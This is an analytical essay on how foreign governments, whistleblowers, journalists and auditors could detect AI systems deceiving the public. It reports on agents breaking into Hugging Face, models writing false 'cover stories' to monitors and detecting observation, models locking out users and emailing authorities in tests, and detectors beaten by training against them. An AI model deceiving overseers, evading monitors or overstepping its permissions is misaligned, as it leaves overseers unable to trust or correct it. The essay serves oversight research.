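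In the fraud record, auditors come closest to being a watchdog that depends on what it watches, since the company both pays them and supplies their information. Even so, their share of exposures quadrupled after the reforms of 2002. It may therefore be possible to improve such a watchdog without making it fully independent. But financial auditors had an important advantage because they could check the books against bank balances, invoices and warehouse stock. An auditor of AI systems has much less evidence for checking a claim that the systems are under control.

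## Foreign governments as outside observers

Unlike an AI auditor, a foreign government has its own intelligence service, perhaps its own AI models, and no need to please the developer it examines. It may also want to embarrass a rival country. Governments have already published unflattering tests of each other's AI, but they tested only what they knew how to measure, and their officials often had reasons not to discuss the rest.

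### Measuring another country's slant

In April 2025, the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) published *DeepSeek Unmasked*, which accused the Chinese company's model of covertly censoring and manipulating information as Chinese law requires. Five months later, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading CCP narratives as American models did. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives the rates for DeepSeek V3.1 as 5 per cent of answers in English and 12 per cent in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the American models.

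In December 2025 CAISI published similar results for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI used a larger set of questions than it had for DeepSeek, so the two models' scores are not comparable. Kimi's answers agreed with about 26 per cent of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7 per cent in English. Someone who tested it only in English would have found about a quarter of the slant in its Chinese answers.

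This kind of test is cheap. Suppose two models repeat false narratives at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂. By a standard formula, the number of independent questions a tester must ask each model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference is about

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

Any government has the resources to ask the roughly 130 questions needed to distinguish a rate of 12 per cent from one of 3 per cent, or the roughly 580 needed to distinguish 5 per cent from 2 per cent.

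But CAISI knew which narratives to look for, because the Chinese Communist Party repeats them in public. A government checking whether AI systems pacify people with false reassurances about AI would first need to know which reassurances were false. CAISI also compared the models it tested with American ones, so its method would miss any bias they all shared.

A government can do better by checking a specific claim. DeepSeek's own figures put its V4 Pro model about level with American models released two months earlier. The US government's CAISI ran tests it had chosen in advance, some of them unpublished, and concluded in May 2026 that V4 was about eight months behind. On a well-known public science test, V4 scored 90 per cent and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91. On an unpublished programming test, they scored 44 and 60. CAISI had reproduced DeepSeek's result on the science test, so DeepSeek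 had not invented it. DeepSeek's figures probably made V4 look better because of the tests it chose, or because the model had been trained on material that resembled the public tests.

Unpublished tests are harder for a developer to prepare for, but outsiders can't rerun them. They have to trust CAISI, and U.S. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made that harder. When CAISI released its first DeepSeek report, he described it as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that American AI dominates. A Chinese reader could reasonably wonder whether CAISI would have published a result that favored DeepSeek.

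### Which models a foreign state can examine

Chinese developers release many of their best models as open weights, which anyone can download and run. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the testers downloaded the model from Hugging Face and ran it on their own servers, without sending any questions to Z.ai. The company therefore could not have noticed the test or changed the model's answers during it.

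The leading American models are closed, and foreign testers other than Britain's can normally question only the version on sale. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested how well Moonshot's Kimi K3 and several American models could attack computer systems. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the strongest American models completed an average of 28.5 steps of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, compared with 17 for Kimi K3. Two of the American models finished the whole attack, one in 6 of its 10 attempts and the other in 7.

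The institutes presented the results as evidence that the Chinese model, Kimi K3, was behind. The same figures also show that the American models, tested with their safeguards off, were more dangerous. The public versions of the American models have those safeguards on, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

Outsiders can't switch off safeguards that run on a developer's servers, so British testers need American companies to cooperate. A developer could withdraw that cooperation after a damaging report, which gives the testers a reason to be tactful. The governments with the strongest motive to expose American AI have the least access to it. A Chinese institute, for example, would be unlikely to get the same cooperation.

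Foreign intelligence services could get some of the evidence that outside observers lack by stealing a developer's internal messages or test results. If they published this material without revealing how they got it, the public would have to trust documents of unknown origin.

### Reasons to stay quiet

The break-ins by OpenAI's agents gave Beijing an opportunity to attack American AI in the autumn of 2026, but President Xi Jinping's public remarks were mild. At the White House in September, he called for AI to stay "always under human control", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that he repeated the point in November as a task for both countries. Neither remark singled out an American company.

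China had other interests that an accusation could have harmed. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) describes a government that wanted stable relations with President Donald Trump and was content with a fragile trade truce. An accusation might also have drawn attention to Chinese systems, because Washington could have responded with the results of CAISI's 2025 tests. Those tests found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as leading American ones to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, the same model answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

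Both leaders may also have wanted to avoid public alarm at home. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that this was China's position too. A government that promotes AI to its citizens can't easily warn them that a foreign system has deceived its makers, because those citizens may ask whether domestic systems do the same. A firm faces the same problem when its product might share a competitor's fault.

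A government that depends on foreign models has another reason to stay silent. In November 2026 the American government was considering a rule that would make companies disclose their use of Chinese AI, which suggests that some still used it after more than a year of official warnings. A state whose ministries and businesses run on another country's models would disrupt its own economy by declaring them untrustworthy. Its analysts might also use those models to study the problem, and so miss whatever the models leave out.

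Countries with no large AI company to defend have less to lose by reporting a problem, but they are often less able to detect one. Australia's government, for example, announced the Medicare breach but had not detected it.

### A private line between Washington and Beijing

When American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI risk, in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and raised export controls instead. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) quotes Jake Sullivan, the American national security adviser at the time of the talks, who said Beijing naturally sees American proposals to limit a technology as "a trap". The two countries did agree in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. They became interested in talks again in the spring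 of 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and to hold regular talks on risks and benefits. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". Neither statement defines an incident. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency, announced the same two steps.

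Specialists have suggested what might count as an AI incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo gives the example of an AI agent that enters websites in the other country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closes a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks. A campaign of reassurance would probably fit none of these descriptions, since it involves no unauthorized access and hurts nobody at the time.

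The channel could even reduce public exposure. A government that discovers a fault in the other side's AI can now report it privately, get credit for responsible behaviour and keep its sources secret. If the other government then fixes the fault, people are safer whether or not they hear about it. But the warning may go no further if that government has come to believe the reassurance. The Chinese delegation's response in 2024 shows that officials can take a warning for a manoeuvre.

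But Triolo points out that both countries would first need laws making AI companies report serious incidents to their own governments. More people outside the companies would then know about these incidents, and any of them could leak the information. Under such laws, OpenAI could not legally have spent weeks deciding whether to tell anyone about a serious break-in.

Progress since September is hard to see. Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to establish a direct channel for serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* (The Straits Times), also published before the meeting, quoted investor Stephen Wu, who asked how the text would define an incident and who would be at each end of the line. After the meeting on 19 November, Bessent spoke instead about an agreement that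 humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the same interview, he called Chinese AI models "dangerous" and said attackers were using them.

### West German television in East Germany

A foreign government that overcomes all this still has to reach people who live under someone else's influence. The Cold War provided a large natural experiment. Most East Germans could watch West German television, which was in their own language and outside their government's control, but the signal was too weak in the area around Dresden, in the south-east.

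Kern and Hainmueller (2009), in *Opium for the Masses*, used this accident of geography to estimate what the broadcasts did to political opinion. They analysed once-secret surveys of young East Germans from 1988 and 1989. A simple comparison of viewers with non-viewers would mislead, because people who already disliked the regime may have chosen to watch more. Where someone lived was mostly unrelated to that choice. In its simplest form, the method estimates the effect of watching as

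(average support with reception − average support without) / (share watching with reception − share watching without).

Suppose support was 8 percentage points higher in places that received the signal, and the share of people watching was 80 percentage points higher. Watching would then have raised support by 8 / 0.8 = 10 percentage points among people who watched because the signal reached them.

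East Germans with access to Western television were more satisfied with life in East Germany and more supportive of its government. Kern and Hainmueller's explanation is that people mainly watched entertainment, and that Western films and series made life under the regime more bearable. Applications for permission to leave the country were also more common around Dresden, where most people could not receive Western television. Kern (2011) later found no evidence that the broadcasts made protests spread faster or further in 1989.

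The result depends on Dresden being similar to the rest of the country in everything else that affected political opinion, which nobody can fully verify. Some respondents may also have hidden their views because a state institute was questioning them, but that would distort the comparison only if people did so more in one area than in the other.

### Free access in Beijing

Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, followed about 1,800 university students in Beijing for 18 months and gave some of them, chosen at random, a free tool for bypassing China's internet censorship. Nearly half of those offered the tool never used it, and almost none of those who used it spent time on blocked foreign news sites.

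Another group got the same tool and four months of encouragement, including quizzes that paid students for correct answers they could find in the foreign press. These students began reading it and continued after the payments ended. They learned more about events the Chinese media had censored. They also trusted their government less, became more pessimistic about the economy and were more likely to plan to leave China.

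So the students had underestimated how much the information was worth to them, and temporary encouragement was enough to change that. But they passed little of it on to their roommates. Chen and Yang calculate that because demand is low and word of mouth is weak, censorship could survive even if many more people had uncensored access.

These findings bear on CAISI's tests of Chinese models, which found the most slant in Chinese. The people most affected were therefore Chinese speakers, many of whom live under the same censorship. CAISI published its report in English on an American government website, the kind of source Chen and Yang's students did not look for until someone paid them to.

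### Where the comparisons break down

An exposé of AI would be a single surprising story, whereas West German television broadcast years of mixed programming in which news competed with films. In a country with a free press, domestic newspapers would also repeat the story. Australia's announcement spread this way when VOA, which the American government funds, cited it to explain why Washington and Beijing needed an incident channel. Foreign disclosures can therefore influence officials and journalists even if few members of the public read the original.

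East Germans could also compare what they saw on Western television with their own shops and streets. AI users have no such everyday evidence about whether a model is under control, so they would have less to check a foreign warning against. But someone who believes a warning about an AI product can switch to another the same day, while East Germans who believed Western broadcasts in 1988 could do little except apply to leave.

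Chen and Yang's result may carry over to the United States, because people can be pacified without censorship. American users can already read foreign reports about American AI but lack a reason to look for them, like the students who had access and no encouragement. Many will ask an AI assistant about the news, and the assistant could supply the encouragement that Chen and Yang had to pay for by mentioning a foreign finding whenever it was relevant. It could also leave the finding out or describe it as propaganda from a rival state.

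## Whistleblowers, and the case in which no person knows the truth

Employees of a frontier developer see test results that a foreign government would have to steal. Several have gone public since 2024, and often suffered some harm as a result, and lawmakers have begun to offer them protection. But employees can report only what they have noticed, and an AI system could deceive the public without any person knowing.

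### Warnings that OpenAI ignored

Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees warned top executives by email that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. The employees say OpenAI added no security measures. The *New York Times* saw the messages and described them that September in an article that DT Next also ran, under the title *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. OpenAI told the newspaper that it took such reports seriously and had internal channels for them.

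The two employees had noticed a problem and reported it by email, but the people they told were free to ignore them. The public learned of the emails more than two months after the attack.

Outsiders who reported faults to OpenAI also met resistance. Researchers at the security company Hacktron used one of Anthropic's models to find a way into OpenAI's systems, and told OpenAI in July. OpenAI's chief information security officer called it "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. A rival's AI helped find the fault, but people chose the target and reported the result.

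### Hidden facts and public opinions

The emails revealed something the public could not have known, whereas other insiders have mostly offered opinions. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026 and explained why on X. In October he told the New York City Council that humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI on its current path. As reported in The Korea Times' *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower*, his testimony consisted of forecasts and criticism, and the one incident he cited was already public. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reports that David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, also left and published a critical essay in *The Atlantic*.

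Opinions can still have an effect. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) says that alarm about AI grew after Coxon resigned. Senators were soon debating whether to make developers prove that they take reasonable precautions, though President Trump said existing powers were enough. It is hard to tell how much Coxon contributed, because the heads of several AI companies called for a slower pace in the same few days.

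In November, more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic spoke to Axios. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their most powerful models. That is informed opinion, but the sources also made a factual claim. They said that some unreleased models hide their reasoning or write a false "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. A model that does this is already using, on a small group of people, the kind of deception that pacification would need.

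Outsiders can't easily check the claim because the sources are anonymous and the models are not public. Representative Greg Casar said that Americans deserved to hear from the employees directly, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Public hearings could help if the employees brought test records.

Employees have put their money, and perhaps their jobs, at risk by speaking openly. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the group behind AI 2027, risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her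 for discriminating against a colleague, which she denies.

OpenAI has since fired three safety researchers at the same hour on the same day. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, says that each reported a different, weak reason, and that OpenAI later spoke of a larger breach of trust without saying what it was. *Wall Street Journal* reporting suggests that the firings began with a leak investigation. Outsiders can't tell whether any of the firings was retaliation, but the firings may still make other employees more cautious.

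### What the law protects

American whistleblower laws mostly protect private employees who report lawbreaking, but an AI company can do something dangerous without breaking a law. Sayidali and colleagues say it is unclear whether current law would have protected an OpenAI employee who had foreseen the Hugging Face attack and warned the government.

| Measure | Status in November 2026 | Who can use it | What they can report |
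|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Employees who assess or manage serious safety risks | Dangers from a catastrophic risk, and breaches of the law itself |
| EU AI Office channel | Open since November 2025 | Insiders, anonymously if they wish | Suspected breaches of the EU's AI Act |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Still a bill | Current and former employees and contractors | Security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, and failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger |

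SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if it could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The law's special protection covers reports to the authorities and to certain colleagues, but not to journalists. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group of people the law protects. A federal law could also replace SB 53. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a pending bill that would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control.

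The EU channel lets insiders submit reports but does not itself protect their jobs. The EU's general ban on retaliation was due to cover reports about the AI Act from 2 August 2026.

The American bill is broader than either, but Congress has been slow to act on it. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill in June 2026, and in late September Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reported that it was still pending on 5 November. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* notes that employees would need only to act in good faith, not prove that anyone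 broke the law.

The bill protects whistleblowers' jobs but offers no rewards. In past corporate fraud cases, money did more than job protection to bring employees forward, so the bill seems to rely on the weaker tool. An AI company's staff may also own shares that would lose value if they spoke out, and protection from dismissal does not make up for that loss.

None of these measures fits pacification well. An employee might suspect that the company's reassuring safety reports are wrong without being able to say how. That suspicion hardly identifies a "specific" danger, and the reports may not break any law.

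### A secret that nobody keeps

The leak model in Grimes's 2016 paper keeps the number of people who know a secret constant. His *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* also gives a general version, in which that number, *N*(*t*), changes over time:

*L*(*t*) = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ (1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*(*s*)) d*s*)

The other symbols mean the same as before. The general version suits AI companies because they are increasingly handing their own research and testing to AI, which may leave fewer people with first-hand knowledge of the results.

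Suppose 20 people know a company's safety reports are misleading, and each has a 1 per cent chance per year of revealing it. If the number of people who know stays at 20, the secret has an 84 per cent chance of coming out within ten years. If that number halves every year as AI takes over the work, the chance that the secret ever comes out is about 24 per cent, nearly all of it in the first three years. People who leave can still talk, but they know only about models the company has since replaced.

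If nobody ever knows the truth, *N* is zero, so *L* stays at zero whatever the value of *p*. Better legal protection or larger rewards for whistleblowers would therefore make no difference.

A common objection to estimates like Grimes's is that they depend on who counts as a conspirator. A large agency may employ tens of thousands of people, only a few of whom know about a particular programme. Counting all of them makes *p* look much smaller than it is for the few who know. The model also uses the same *p* for everyone, although a safety researcher with doubts is surely more likely to talk than an executive with a bonus at stake.

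AI companies appear to leak far more than Grimes's estimate of 1 in 250,000 implies. If the two companies had 20,000 employees and 20 of them talked to Axios within a year, *p* would be about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a secret shared by 500 people would have about a 55 per cent chance of coming out within two years, compared with 0.4 per cent on Grimes's figure. The comparison is generous, because telling a reporter about your worries is less dangerous than confessing to a fraud. Even so, it suggests that a company would struggle to keep a large human conspiracy secret, though an AI system that told nobody would not face this risk.

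But people can also discover a secret without a leak. Let *h* be the yearly rate of such discoveries, so that with no leaks

*L*(*t*) = 1 − e^(−*ht*).

If staff see 50 odd results a year, investigate one in ten, and find a hidden deception in one investigation out of 50, then *h* is 50 × 0.1 × 0.02, or 0.1. The chance of discovery within five years is then about 39 per cent. Suspicion seems to have roughly tripled the detection of fraud among Arthur Andersen's clients, and tripling *h* would raise the chance of discovery to about 78 per cent. These inputs are invented, but they show that when no person knows the truth and could leak it, discovery becomes more likely if staff see more odd results, investigate more of them and have better ways of finding the cause.

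### Reporting what nobody has checked

An employee can say something useful without knowing the truth. The two people who emailed OpenAI's executives knew that the company was not watching its models closely enough, even though they didn't know that an attack was coming. Similarly, Coxon testified mainly that developers don't know how to stop AI systems from developing their own goals.

This kind of report could seriously undermine a campaign of reassurance. If a company announces that its AI is under control, an insider may be able to show that nobody ran the tests needed to support the claim, which is much easier than proving that the AI is out of control. But an insider can do this only if people know which tests took place, and a company that lets AI plan, run and summarise its tests may lose track of them.

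Odd results could also reveal a deception that no person knows about. One OpenAI team saw agents using a makeshift message board weeks before the Hugging Face attack but didn't understand what it would lead to. Staff at an AI company see strange behaviour all the time, though, and most of it probably has an ordinary explanation. If they treated every oddity as a possible deception, they would have little time for other work.

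A capable model might also behave oddly only when it doesn't detect anyone watching. OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam said in September that models are getting better at detecting when people are watching them, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks*. The staff who study the tests most carefully could then be misled the most.

### Searching logs and looking inside models

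Stored logs helped OpenAI find the Medicare breach, and they have also revealed unauthorised internet access that nobody had noticed at the time. DT Next reports that the company found this access by searching its records after one of its models got past new safeguards in September 2026.

False reassurances would be harder to find. Suppose 300 conversations in a huge archive contain a deceptive answer, and investigators read a random 1 per cent of the archive. They have a 95 per cent chance of reading at least one of the 300. But if they do not know what to look for, and would recognise a deceptive answer only one time in a hundred, their chance of catching any of them is about 3 per cent.

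Many logs also contain the reasoning a model wrote before it acted, which could show investigators why it said something. The "cover stories" Mills describes would make this evidence unreliable. A false explanation may be worse than none, because investigators could take it as proof that the model meant well.

Interpretability research tries to get around this by studying a model's internal activity instead of its words. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to look for anything worrying. Three teams found the aim. The fourth, which could question the model but not see its internal workings or training data, failed. A rival firm or foreign government that tests a closed model has the same limited access as the fourth team. The developer's own staff could do better, but the teams in this experiment knew they were supposed to find something,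 and the researchers who had planted the aim could tell them whether they were right.

When the deception is real, nobody can confirm the answer in that way, so false alarms are a serious problem. Suppose a detector flags 90 per cent of deceptive answers and 5 per cent of honest ones, and that 10 answers in 10,000 are deceptive. It flags 9 deceptive answers and about 500 honest ones, so fewer than 2 per cent of its alarms are real. If a second detector has the same accuracy and independent errors, about 24 per cent of the answers that both flag are deceptive, which is probably enough to justify a close look. But a sophisticated model that could fool one detector might fool both.

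Developers could also make a detector unreliable by training against it. If they train a model until the detector stops flagging it, they may have either removed the deception or taught the model to deceive in ways the detector misses. Keeping one detector out of training would reduce this risk, provided that the developers did not keep discarding models until one passed that detector.

### AI systems that report wrongdoing themselves

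An AI system could take the insider's place by reporting what it saw. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a document about the model's tests and risks, describes something similar. In invented scenarios, the model found its users doing something seriously wrong, such as falsifying drug trial data. When it could run commands on a computer and had been instructed to act boldly, it often locked users out of systems or emailed journalists and law-enforcement officials.

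Anthropic presented this as a reason for caution, saying that such intervention might be appropriate in principle but could misfire if users gave the model incomplete or misleading information. Even rare mistakes add up in widely used AI products. An assistant that handled 100 million conversations daily and wrongly reported one in a million would make 100 false accusations a day. People could also deliberately provoke false accusations, for example by giving a competitor's AI agent forged documents.

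The scenarios involved human wrongdoing, with the evidence in plain view. A model would find deception by another AI harder to recognise, and experiments give mixed evidence on whether it would report it. The model could also be the deceiver. If it reported every embezzler it found, it would earn a reputation for honesty, and people would be less likely to suspect it of hiding anything about itself.

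AI informers are also easier to silence than human ones. If a company dislikes what its model reports, it can train the next version not to make such reports. Neither SB 53 nor the American bill would treat that as retaliation, since both protect only people. Companies have a commercial reason to do this too, because few customers want an assistant that might report them to the police.

Developers could keep some of the benefit by having the model report only to a named person in the company. A false accusation would then do much less harm. But that person could ignore a true one, just as OpenAI's executives ignored the two employees. Copying the reports to a regulator would make them harder to suppress, if the regulator had enough staff to investigate them.

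## How far journalists, auditors and researchers rely on the AI they examine

A regulator without enough staff could use AI to read such reports, and many people who might expose an AI company already use AI in their work. They can also depend on AI companies for money or access. For example, a newspaper might sell its articles to a developer, and an auditor might need to see unreleased models. A biased AI tool can mislead investigators who want the truth, and depending on a company for money or access can give them a reason to keep quiet about what they find.

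### AI in the newsroom

The best evidence on journalists comes from the Reuters Institute's *AI adoption by UK journalists and their newsrooms*, a broadly representative survey of 1,004 British journalists between August and November 2024. Of those surveyed, 56 per cent used AI at work at least once a week and 16 per cent had never used it. The table shows some of the tasks they used it for.

| Task | Journalists who use AI for it at least monthly |
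|---|---|
| Transcription and captioning | 49% |
| Translation | 33% |
| Story research | 22% |
| Checking facts and sources | 12% |
| Writing first drafts | 10% |

A journalist can check a transcript against the recording, but noticing what a research tool has left out is much harder. Editors may not know to check for omissions, because they may not know that a journalist used AI for research. Story research ranked fourth among the journalists' own uses of AI but only eighth among the uses they saw at their outlets. The Reuters Institute suggests that some journalists may not feel comfortable telling colleagues that they use AI this way.

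Use has probably grown since. RBR's *Shrinking Newsrooms Push Journalists Deeper Into AI Adoption* reports that in a survey of 1,899 journalists in 19 markets by the software company Cision, the share using no AI tools fell from 33 per cent in 2025 to 21 per cent in 2026. Media Minute's *Tool Of The Trade* cites a survey by another company, Muck Rack, in which 82 per cent of journalists used AI and 47 per cent used ChatGPT. Medianet found a lower figure among 803 Australian journalists, 54 per cent, but their uses included summarising documents and background research. All three companies sell services to public relations staff, and their samples may not represent the profession.

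Few newsrooms let AI work alone. *Cultural resistance hampers use of AI in newsrooms, new global survey finds* (Mayhew, 2026) reports on a survey of 448 people in 86 countries, most of them editors or executives. Transcription and translation were the most common uses of AI, at 78 per cent, but only 10 per cent used AI agents for this work, and agents were even rarer in other tasks.

In the British survey, 57 per cent of journalists said their main outlet got all its AI tools from outside suppliers, and only 27 per cent said it had rules on AI bias. Sina Thäsler-Kordonouri, one of the survey's authors, told her university, LMU Munich, that staff at poorer outlets would depend more on outside tools.

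*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) found that local papers publish more AI-written text than national ones. The rate was above 15 per cent at two small chains and below 1 per cent at Hearst and at Nash Holdings, which owns the *Washington Post*. Newspapers rarely disclosed this use, yet all ten news organisations in *Local Differences, Global Lessons* (2025) required labels on AI output, so written policies may not show what newsrooms do. The difference between local and national papers is mildly reassuring for big investigations, because a few rich national publications uncovered most of the corporate frauds that the press exposed.

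### Payments to publishers

AI companies signed 91 confirmed licensing deals with news publishers between 2023 and 2026, according to OtterlyAI and PressRanger's *AI Licensing Deals Study* (2026). These deals let a company use a publisher's articles to train its models or answer users' questions. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) cites reports that OpenAI's deal with News Corp, which owns the *Wall Street Journal*, was worth more than $250 million. Digiday's *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* puts a later News Corp deal with Meta at up to $50 million a year. Anthropic first paid a news publisher, the Associated Press, in November 2026, according to Ehsan's *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (2026).

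The Decoder reports that the journalism professor Jeff Jarvis has called OpenAI's payments essentially hush money. News Corp's deal with Meta is worth well under 1 per cent of the company's annual revenue of more than $8 billion, so it seems unlikely to buy the company's silence on its own.

Small newsrooms are more exposed to financial dependence on AI companies. Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026) reports that OpenAI has promised another $5 million over two years to the American Journalism Project, which funds non-profit local news. Split evenly among 50 newsrooms, that would be $50,000 a year each, roughly one reporter's salary. OpenAI also paid for Axios to open newsrooms in four American cities. Tom Rubin, OpenAI's head of intellectual property, describes the local deals as part of the company's mission and not a commercial necessity.

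Nobody seems to have measured whether such payments change coverage. Axios disclosed its own deal in that article and said it had editorial independence. It also reported that OpenAI had missed warning signs before the Hugging Face attack, and later that employees feared the company's unreleased models. The *Wall Street Journal* investigated OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers despite its owner's deal. These stories show that the money does not stop all criticism, but we can't tell from them whether editors dropped other stories. A better test would compare the change in an outlet's coverage after a deal with the change over the same months at similar outlets without one.

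OpenAI's choice of partners may limit its influence. The Reuters Institute reports that it appears to sign one publisher per country, usually the largest. Other publishers remain free to publish, and a single free outlet can defeat an attempt to buy silence, as happened in Peru. Press Gazette's *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR* says OpenAI has around 20 publisher deals and faces a similar number of lawsuits. The *New York Times*, which published the story about the employees' ignored warnings, is among those suing. A publisher that is suing OpenAI has little to lose by criticising it, although OpenAI could dismiss the criticism as part of the dispute.

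Publishers may come to value their place in AI answers more than the fees AI companies pay them. OtterlyAI and PressRanger, which sell services related to AI search and publicity, found that pages from outlets with OpenAI deals received 48 per cent more citations in ChatGPT than pages from other outlets. But these outlets had nearly the same advantage, 46 per cent, across all AI search platforms combined, so much of the difference could come from OpenAI choosing prominent publishers rather than ChatGPT favouring OpenAI's partners.

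### Companies that control the evidence

A journalist who takes no money from AI companies may still rely on them for facts. *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (2024) found coverage that focused heavily on products, drew on company sources and was largely uncritical. It attributes this partly to a shortage of expert writers and to journalists' habit of treating each launch as a separate event. A reporter who relies on company sources could repeat a false reassurance without any pressure from the company.

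Experts face the same shortage of independent evidence. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that information on how far AI has automated AI research comes almost entirely from "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures of this automation and of people's ability to oversee it.

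Outside evaluators need a developer's permission to test an unreleased model or read internal records, even if someone else pays them. This applies to METR, which takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations but has accepted free model access and computing credits, and to Britain's AI Security Institute, which is publicly funded.

This did not stop METR from publishing a harsh review in May 2026 of what Anthropic's February risk report said about automated AI research. METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing, and said its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. In a 2025 METR trial, 16 experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20 per cent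 faster, when it had slowed them down by 19 per cent.

Anthropic has since said it will let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its employees (Bloomberg reporter Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*). The evaluators could look for evidence that the company had not thought to provide. But the arrangement is voluntary, and Anthropic could end it or replace evaluators it found too critical.

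### Claude's ratings of Claude

Employee-level access would let evaluators check figures that AI systems now produce about themselves. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its research Claude does. The index uses a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous AI), which Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

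IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from a Chinese technology site, describes the method:

1. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents.
2. It sorted them into 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level.
3. Claude investigated how people and AI did the work in each category.
4. Separate Claude models rated the level of automation.

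A simple model shows which rating errors would matter. Let *t* be the true share of work that Claude leads, *s* the chance that the raters recognise such work, and *f* the chance that they give the same rating to other work by mistake. The measured share is then

*st* + *f*(1 − *t*).

If the same raters produced the February figure, *f* must have been below about 1 per cent then. Overrating could therefore explain the rise to 26 per cent only if the raters have become much more prone to it. That is possible, because more of the work may now fall just short of AL4, where it is easy to misjudge.

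Underrating Claude's role would be more useful to a system trying to reassure people, and the February figure can't rule it out. If the raters recognised only two-thirds of the work that Claude led and made no other mistakes, the true share in August would have been 39 per cent. Outside experts could check for underrating by rating the 378 detailed categories themselves, if they could see the underlying records.

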